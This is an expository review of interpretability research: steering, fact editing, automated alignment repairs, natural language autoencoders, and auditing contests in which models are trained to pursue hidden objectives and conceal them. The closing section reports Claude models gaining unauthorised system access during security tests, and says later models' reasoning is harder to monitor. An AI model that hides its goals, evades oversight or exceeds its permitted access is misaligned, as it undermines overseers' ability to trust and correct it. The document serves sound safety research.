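| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 11 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
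| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The first two rows come from a different model, Steerling-8B, and cover only the hazards the physician wrote. Steerling-8B has a concept bottleneck of 33,732 named concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1 that a user can overwrite. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed hazards, and tried setting them to five values from 0 to 1. The best value was 0, even though switching off concepts associated with hazards should make the model less likely to report a hazard. Switching off random concepts worked slightly better than switching off the chosen ones.

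The chosen concepts in the bottleneck were almost equally active when the model caught a hazard (0.053 on average) and when it missed one (0.051), so there was little for steering to correct. Basu and colleagues also suspect that much of the model's computation bypasses the concepts. In the Pong agents, by contrast, deleting the opponent worked because the part that chose the moves received only the listed objects and their relations.

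For the second intervention, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to the average level those features had in cases the model caught, and then to twice that level. Neither setting corrected any errors or caused new ones. The researchers think later layers compensated for the change.

Another possibility is that the features did not cause the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to green and are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature concerns numerical colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question asks for the code for green. The researchers could tell the two features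 apart by which later features each one influences. In a test with ten groups of similar-looking features, this information made a language model only modestly better at picking out the effective one.

A result of exactly zero is also somewhat suspicious. The intervention replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few answers even with random features. The edit may not have reached the model because of a silent bug, like those in reinforcement learning programs. Comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit would show whether it did.

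The third and fourth interventions are almost the same. Both compute a direction from Qwen's activations on the hazards:

direction = average for caught hazards − average for missed hazards

Both methods scale this direction to length 1, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the activations. Activation patching did this at layer 22, which the researchers chose using the logit lens, a method that converts a layer's activations into scores for words. Scores for words such as "911" and "ambulance" differed most at that layer between caught and missed hazards. The steering vector used layer 23, where the probe worked best. At strength 5 the net gains were 11 and 10, so the two are better seen as versions of one method than as independent tests.

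At strength 1, a random direction changed about as many answers as the steering vector did. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with steering, because the model's original answers involved random sampling, while the steered answers always used the most probable next token. At strength 5, the steering vector improved the results and the random direction made them worse, so the direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10, where the steering vector did best.

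They also tried the simplest alternative on Steerling-8B, adding a sentence to the prompt asking the model to watch for signs of urgency such as allergic reactions or suicidal thoughts. They show the result in a chart without giving the number. Comparing this prompt with the strongest steering vector on Qwen would have been more useful.

### Whether the tools or the idea failed

Basu and colleagues conclude that steering may have "fundamental limitations". A better autoencoder might also fail, but theirs was too weak a test to support such a broad conclusion. They trained it on about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases, which is fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, which is too many for a short description of a layer with 3,584 activations. More than a fifth of all the features were "associated with hazards".

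Other limits could make steering look better than it was. The researchers calculated the steering vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so it might do worse on new ones. The table also leaves out the harmless cases, where steering towards "hazard" could cause more false alarms. And because the researchers used the original list of phrases to define caught and missed hazards, the vector may partly encode writing style. An answer that only changed from "contact the patient's provider" to "contact your provider" would count as a repair.

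The study shows that steering can leave most of the recorded errors uncorrected even when the probe is very accurate. It tested two small models on one task, so it can't show that this is true in general. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. This seems more promising because the model's answers wouldn't have to change, but someone would first have to test the probe on hazards and harmless cases from the same source.

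### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Researchers had already run into a similar problem when they edited facts in language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

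1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the program saves every activation.
2. The program adds random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but restores one of the saved activations. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carries some of the missing information.

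Across 1,000 facts, strong effects appeared in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They came mainly from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that contain its neurons.

Meng and colleagues then treated the weights W of one MLP as a lookup table. A list of activations k stands for the subject, and W·k retrieves what the model associates with it. Their editing method, ROME, makes k retrieve a new value v:

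new W = W + (v − W·k)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ·k)

The matrix C records how the activations for different subjects usually overlap, which helps limit the edit's effect on other facts. In the simplest case, the activation for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the activation for the Louvre is (0, 1). W maps the first to (1, 0), which represents Seattle, and the second to (0, 1), which represents Paris. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the edit adds (−1, 1) to the first column of W. The second column stays the same, so the Louvre remains in Paris.

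In a test with 10,000 facts, models edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% after ordinary further training of one layer. On a harder set of false statements, ROME was the only method tested whose edits carried over to other wordings without changing answers about similar subjects.

This success seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this individually for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and it was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation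 in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked at nearly every layer they tried, including layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. They suggest this happens because each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with several editing methods, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The results cover short factual sentences and fairly small models. They still consider tracing informative about where a model carries a fact.

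Locating a fault and choosing where to repair it can therefore require separate tests. Even if switching off one component removes the failure, changing a different one might be a better repair.

### Web agents that invent buttons

Aghzal and colleagues studied a fault in the same Qwen model that Basu and colleagues used, but with the model acting as an agent on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page, with an instruction to choose one. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, the model tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have. It could have clicked "Shop" instead.

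The logit lens partly explained why the model invented elements. When it did so, its later layers favoured generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The model seems to settle on a plausible way to do the task without matching it to the page. A probe could predict the error before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80.

Steering worked much better here than in the triage study. Aghzal and colleagues fixed 85% of the invented actions and broke 7% of the valid ones by pushing the activations along a probe's direction just as the model began to specify the page element. If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, the invented share would fall from about 33% to about 10%. Invented actions may have been easier to correct because the error concerns one short part of the output, and a program can check exactly whether an action is on the list.

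But the same steering fixed only 58% of the errors when the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format. The direction therefore encoded something about the format as well as the fault.

Attempts to find the parts of the network responsible were even less successful. The best combination of changes, which strengthened the attention heads in one layer and weakened the MLPs in three, fixed 8.9% of the errors. Amplifying single MLPs turned valid actions into errors, but these were often meaningless strings rather than the plausible search boxes that the model normally invented. Adding noise to the list of actions showed that the list influenced the choice of "Search", but did not show which entries mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the model could also copy its answer from an earlier action, so the source of the information varied.

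A developer could probably remove this fault without any of these methods. The software that builds the list could reject any action not on it, or let the model answer with only an action's number. This wouldn't ensure that the chosen action helps with the task, but steering doesn't either, since the 85% figure includes every case where the model switched to any action on the list.

### Training away ten failures

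Basu and colleagues suggest that further training might work where steering failed, because it can change how the model turns its activations into an answer, but they did not try this on triage. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried it on ten other faults, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and making claims that a source doesn't support.

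In the experiment, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, trying to repair an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write the code. Training was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and they weren't allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers.

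Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, and the total score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A method that left either benchmark unimproved scored 0, so the agents could not succeed by improving only one benchmark.

The deception experiment is the closest to the triage problem. Gemma 2, a small Google model, correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally. It may give a false answer if the user offers a tip for an answer they like, or if a document in the prompt names Sydney as the capital. The most successful method trained the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gave to neutral questions. To stop the model from learning to contradict everything, the agent included pairs of prompts that were identical except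 for whether a stated fact was true. The method closed 82% of the gap.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not used. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected proposals from 28 safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal each time. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. Each winning method was also the best of about 150.

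None of this required the agents to find out how the models produced their errors, but the agents did use explanations from earlier research. The deception method changed only the attention weights because previous work had located facts in the MLPs. Many of the methods against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) edited a direction in the activations linked to refusal. It is hard to know how much these choices helped, and Hase and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt the first.

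Repairing each of the ten faults lowered scores for following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The experiment's safeguard against such damage could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. By a strict standard, some of these methods replaced one fault with a milder one.

One team of agents used a single benchmark to train a model to resist instructions hidden in the text it processed. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Without an explanation of the fault, researchers have to rely mainly on varied tests to show that a repair has changed more than the model's behaviour on one kind of question.

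Training by trial and error therefore works best when people can already measure the fault well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where research is hard to check, automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that nobody notices. With a flawed measure like the triage score, an agent rewarded for raising Qwen's original 45% could reach about 73% by teaching it to write "your doctor" instead of "the patient's provider", without helping it catch any more hazards.

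## How a language error in Claude was traced to its training data

In the triage study, researchers could read hazards in a model's activations, but changing the activations mostly failed to correct its answers. Anthropic's researchers instead used activations to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had begun answering English prompts in other languages. They translated the activations into written descriptions, which led them to suspect a particular fault in the training data.

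### From a Russian reply to half-translated examples

Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 (copies of the model saved during training) sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with natural language autoencoders, which produce a few short paragraphs about the activations at a single token.

The researchers read these descriptions for a conversation that had ended in a Russian reply. According to the descriptions, the user's first language was Russian, not English. This guess did not seem to depend on the user's mention of vodka. The word "Russian" already appeared in descriptions of earlier tokens, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

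The researchers then counted the language names in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages rarely appeared, so the tool wasn't producing language names at random.

The model often seemed to settle on a language before the prompt contained any reasonable clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. Suppose a Russian speaker asks how to return a train ticket from Kazan to Moscow and gets an answer in Russian. If a program translates only the question, the example pairs an English question with a Russian answer. The model can predict the language of that answer only from traces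 of Russian in the question, such as the place names. Many examples like this would teach it to guess each user's first language and reply in it.

The researchers later found training data that matched this description. This was the strongest evidence for the diagnosis, because the prediction was specific and could easily have been wrong. The champagne test only showed that the word "vodka" wasn't necessary, and the counts showed what the activations contained but not how training had produced it.

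Finding the malformed examples doesn't prove that they caused the fault. To test that, someone would have to retrain the model without them and see whether it stopped switching languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such test and say only that the data corroborated their hypothesis, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the data the cause. Neither account describes a repair, such as deleting the examples or translating their replies.

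A simpler method might also have found the data. The error alone is enough reason to run a language-detection program that lists every training example with an English prompt and a reply in another language. The list would include legitimate examples, such as translation requests, but someone could filter those out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their tool was useful because researchers didn't need a hypothesis to use it. A linear probe could have tested whether the model represented the user as Russian, but only after someone had thought of that possibility. This is a good argument for using the tool's descriptions instead of probes, but a weaker one for using them instead of searching the data.

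The descriptions also helped the researchers trace a second fault to the training data. Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem, for example 48 when its written working repeatedly came to 24. In this case, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

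1. The model under study reads some text, and the program saves its activations h at one layer for one token.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new list of activations, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. Its action is the description, and its reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², which rises as the reconstruction ĥ gets closer to the original activation h. The reconstructor learns by supervised learning, with h as the correct answer. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but from a fixed dictionary of features that someone then has to interpret.

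The researchers measure the quality of the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose an activation is a single number, and its values for three tokens are 2, 4 and 6. Always guessing the average, 4, gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which total 8. If the reconstructor returns 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, which total 2, so the variance explained is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average.

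An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received activations in place of a word. To prepare the two copies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet broke off. They then trained both copies on these guesses, which usually brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

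The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and used the difference between the activations as a steering vector. When they applied it strongly enough,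 "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled.

### Invented details

The same description of the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. False statements like this are common. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of statements about the general theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those giving a specific detail. Many of the false statements were still related to the text. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The share of false statements stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

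Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for statements that recur at several tokens, which were more often true. They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true statement worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much to check any single statement this way.

Another investigation shows how the researchers used descriptions that might be partly wrong. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers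 concluded that it hadn't planned to deceive. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how features affect one another and the output, to check whether the model had worked out the answer early and relied on it. The graphs also showed an early answer ending in 91 outweighing the tool's result.

### Training on false descriptions

Other researchers have since tested how much an autoencoder's descriptions depend on the guesses used to prepare it. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. For one autoencoder, they told Claude to make every guess false but related to the text. Another Claude model then judged whether the autoencoders' statements were plausible, meaning true of the text.

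| | Prepared with ordinary guesses | Prepared with false guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after preparation | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after preparation | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder prepared with false guesses eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's statements less plausible.

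One possible explanation is that a few true details are enough to rebuild most of an activation. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when told to invent things. The researchers also prepared an autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each guess, which is about the end of the snippet, and it reached 0.67. Another explanation is that the false statements vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to decode.

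Training did remove material that was merely irrelevant. When the researchers ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps.

These autoencoders were small and produced many more false statements than Anthropic's, so the exact percentages may not apply to Claude. But the experiment shows that a high fraction of variance explained is not evidence that a description is true. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder supports this, since it produced fewer false statements than the ones for Qwen even though it explained less of the variance (0.61).

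A single description is therefore best treated as a lead. In the language investigation, the evidence came from comparing languages across five conversations and from finding the predicted data. If the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would probably have found nothing and lost only some time.

The descriptions are riskier to use as evidence when nothing outside the model can be used to check them. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude's activations represent the idea that it is being tested when its answers don't mention this. They couldn't observe the true rate directly, so they checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. It was higher in tests than in real conversations, and steering moved it in the predicted direction. It also stayed the same or fell when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. These results support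 using the rate to compare situations, but not to measure how often the model represents being tested.

### Looking for a planted motive

A stricter test of such tools is a contest in which an investigator looks for a fault that researchers have planted. Anthropic first held one with four teams of people, who investigated a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The researchers had invented an academic paper about reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the paper, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained the language model on documents about the paper, then trained it to exploit most of the biases and to hide that it did so.

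Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the contest with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target and an AI agent as the investigator. To win, the agent had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour: the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder won 12 to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

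In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The autoencoder's own training text didn't mention the fake paper. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the faulty model, so it already contained some information about the paper, as it would in a real investigation.

The improvement is clear, but the autoencoder had some advantages. Earlier research had located the relevant feature near the middle of the network, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder there. The output of one trained on a later layer never mentioned reward model biases, although it often named individual biases. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules had undervalued it. The autoencoder didn't significantly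 increase the number of individual odd behaviours that agents found.

Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about the fake paper, did well with search alone, and the autoencoder did not improve their results. When they could also search data from later stages, they did worse because they spent most of their time searching the later data, and here the autoencoder did help. A developer who can search the training data may therefore benefit most from a description when it suggests what to search for.

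### Useful tools that don't help the investigator

Three of the four human teams in the original contest found the hidden objective, but people can't repeat a contest once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and used AI agents instead of people to look for them. One copy flatters its users, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

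The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| Tool given to the agent in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
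|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't require examining the model's internals. One of them, raw text completion, has the model continue text outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned to withhold in conversation. But without a helper model to write varied prompts, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

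Tools that use the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can produce relevant evidence in separate tests and still not help an agent investigate. They identify three reasons:

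- **Agents don't use the tool enough.** In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.
- **The tool distracts them.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these.
- **They don't draw the right conclusion.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the agents asked only general coding questions.

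A tool's success in one case also may not show that the tool was needed. In *AuditBench*'s tests on a model with a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. But forcing the first words of the model's answers, with prompts from a helper model, raised it to 15 without using activations. *AuditBench* came out before natural language autoencoders and did not test them.

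Results from planted faults may not carry over to real ones either. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily researchers can detect a planted behaviour depends strongly on how it was trained into the model, and that more realistic training methods often made it harder to detect. The half-translated examples were part of Claude's ordinary training, so the language fault is better evidence in this respect than a contest, though it is only one case.

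### Asking the model instead

If a model will explain its own behaviour, an investigator may not need to look inside it. *Pando* (2026) separates what can be learned from a model's explanations from what can be learned from its internals. Its models follow a hidden rule for making a decision, such as whether to buy a car. Some explain their decisions truthfully, some give misleading explanations and some give none. The paper compares each interpretability tool with an investigator who can only question the model, and gives both the same budget and the same record of questions and answers.

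*How to train your model organism* (2026) reruns this contest on 80 rules and describes the procedure. One language model receives ten of the decisions and the tool's output, then writes down its guess at the rule. A second language model uses the written rule to predict 90 other decisions. If it gets 72 right, the tool scores 80%.

When the models' explanations were truthful, questioning them worked at least as well as any tool that looked inside the models. When the explanations were missing or misleading, *Pando* found that gradient-based attribution was the useful approach, while most tools that looked inside failed. This is rather surprising, given how poorly attribution did on image classifiers, but *Pando* studies a narrow question about a decision with a definite rule.

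*ALMANACS* (2023) tested whether an explanation helps another language model predict what the explained model will do. Averaged over all topics, none of the four explanation methods, which included integrated gradients and written explanations, did better than no explanation. The two models it studied are old, and predicting a model's answers is different from finding a fault. Rachum and colleagues cite the result as a reason to include attempts without explanations in their planned contest involving broken reinforcement learning agents.

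None of these contests closely resembles the language investigation. In *AuditBench*, the agent has to find out what the model is doing wrong, whereas the researchers could easily see that Claude was answering in Russian and needed to find the cause. Questioning the model might not have revealed it, because a model has no reliable record of the examples that shaped its weights. Only the contest with the fake paper tested something similar, and the autoencoder helped most clearly there when the agent couldn't search the data.

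### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift towards finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey gives several reasons for this shift. The first is that current safety work already needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour and to predict how training will change a model.

A second reason is that developers may learn less from what future models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the case for relying on questions and written answers, which did so well in *AuditBench* and *Pando*, because later models' answers may be less informative than those of the models tested there.

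Lindsey also points to recent incidents that someone has to explain to the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after an outside company's test environment accidentally gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames weak operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

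Such behaviour may be harder to trace than the language fault. Anthropic notes that the responsible training data may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible. An investigator would then have to learn more from the model itself. Natural language autoencoders can help with part of a conversation, but they generate hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, which makes them impractical for whole conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. The investigator must therefore choose which moments to examine. Linear probes or sparse autoencoders are more realistic for continuous monitoring.
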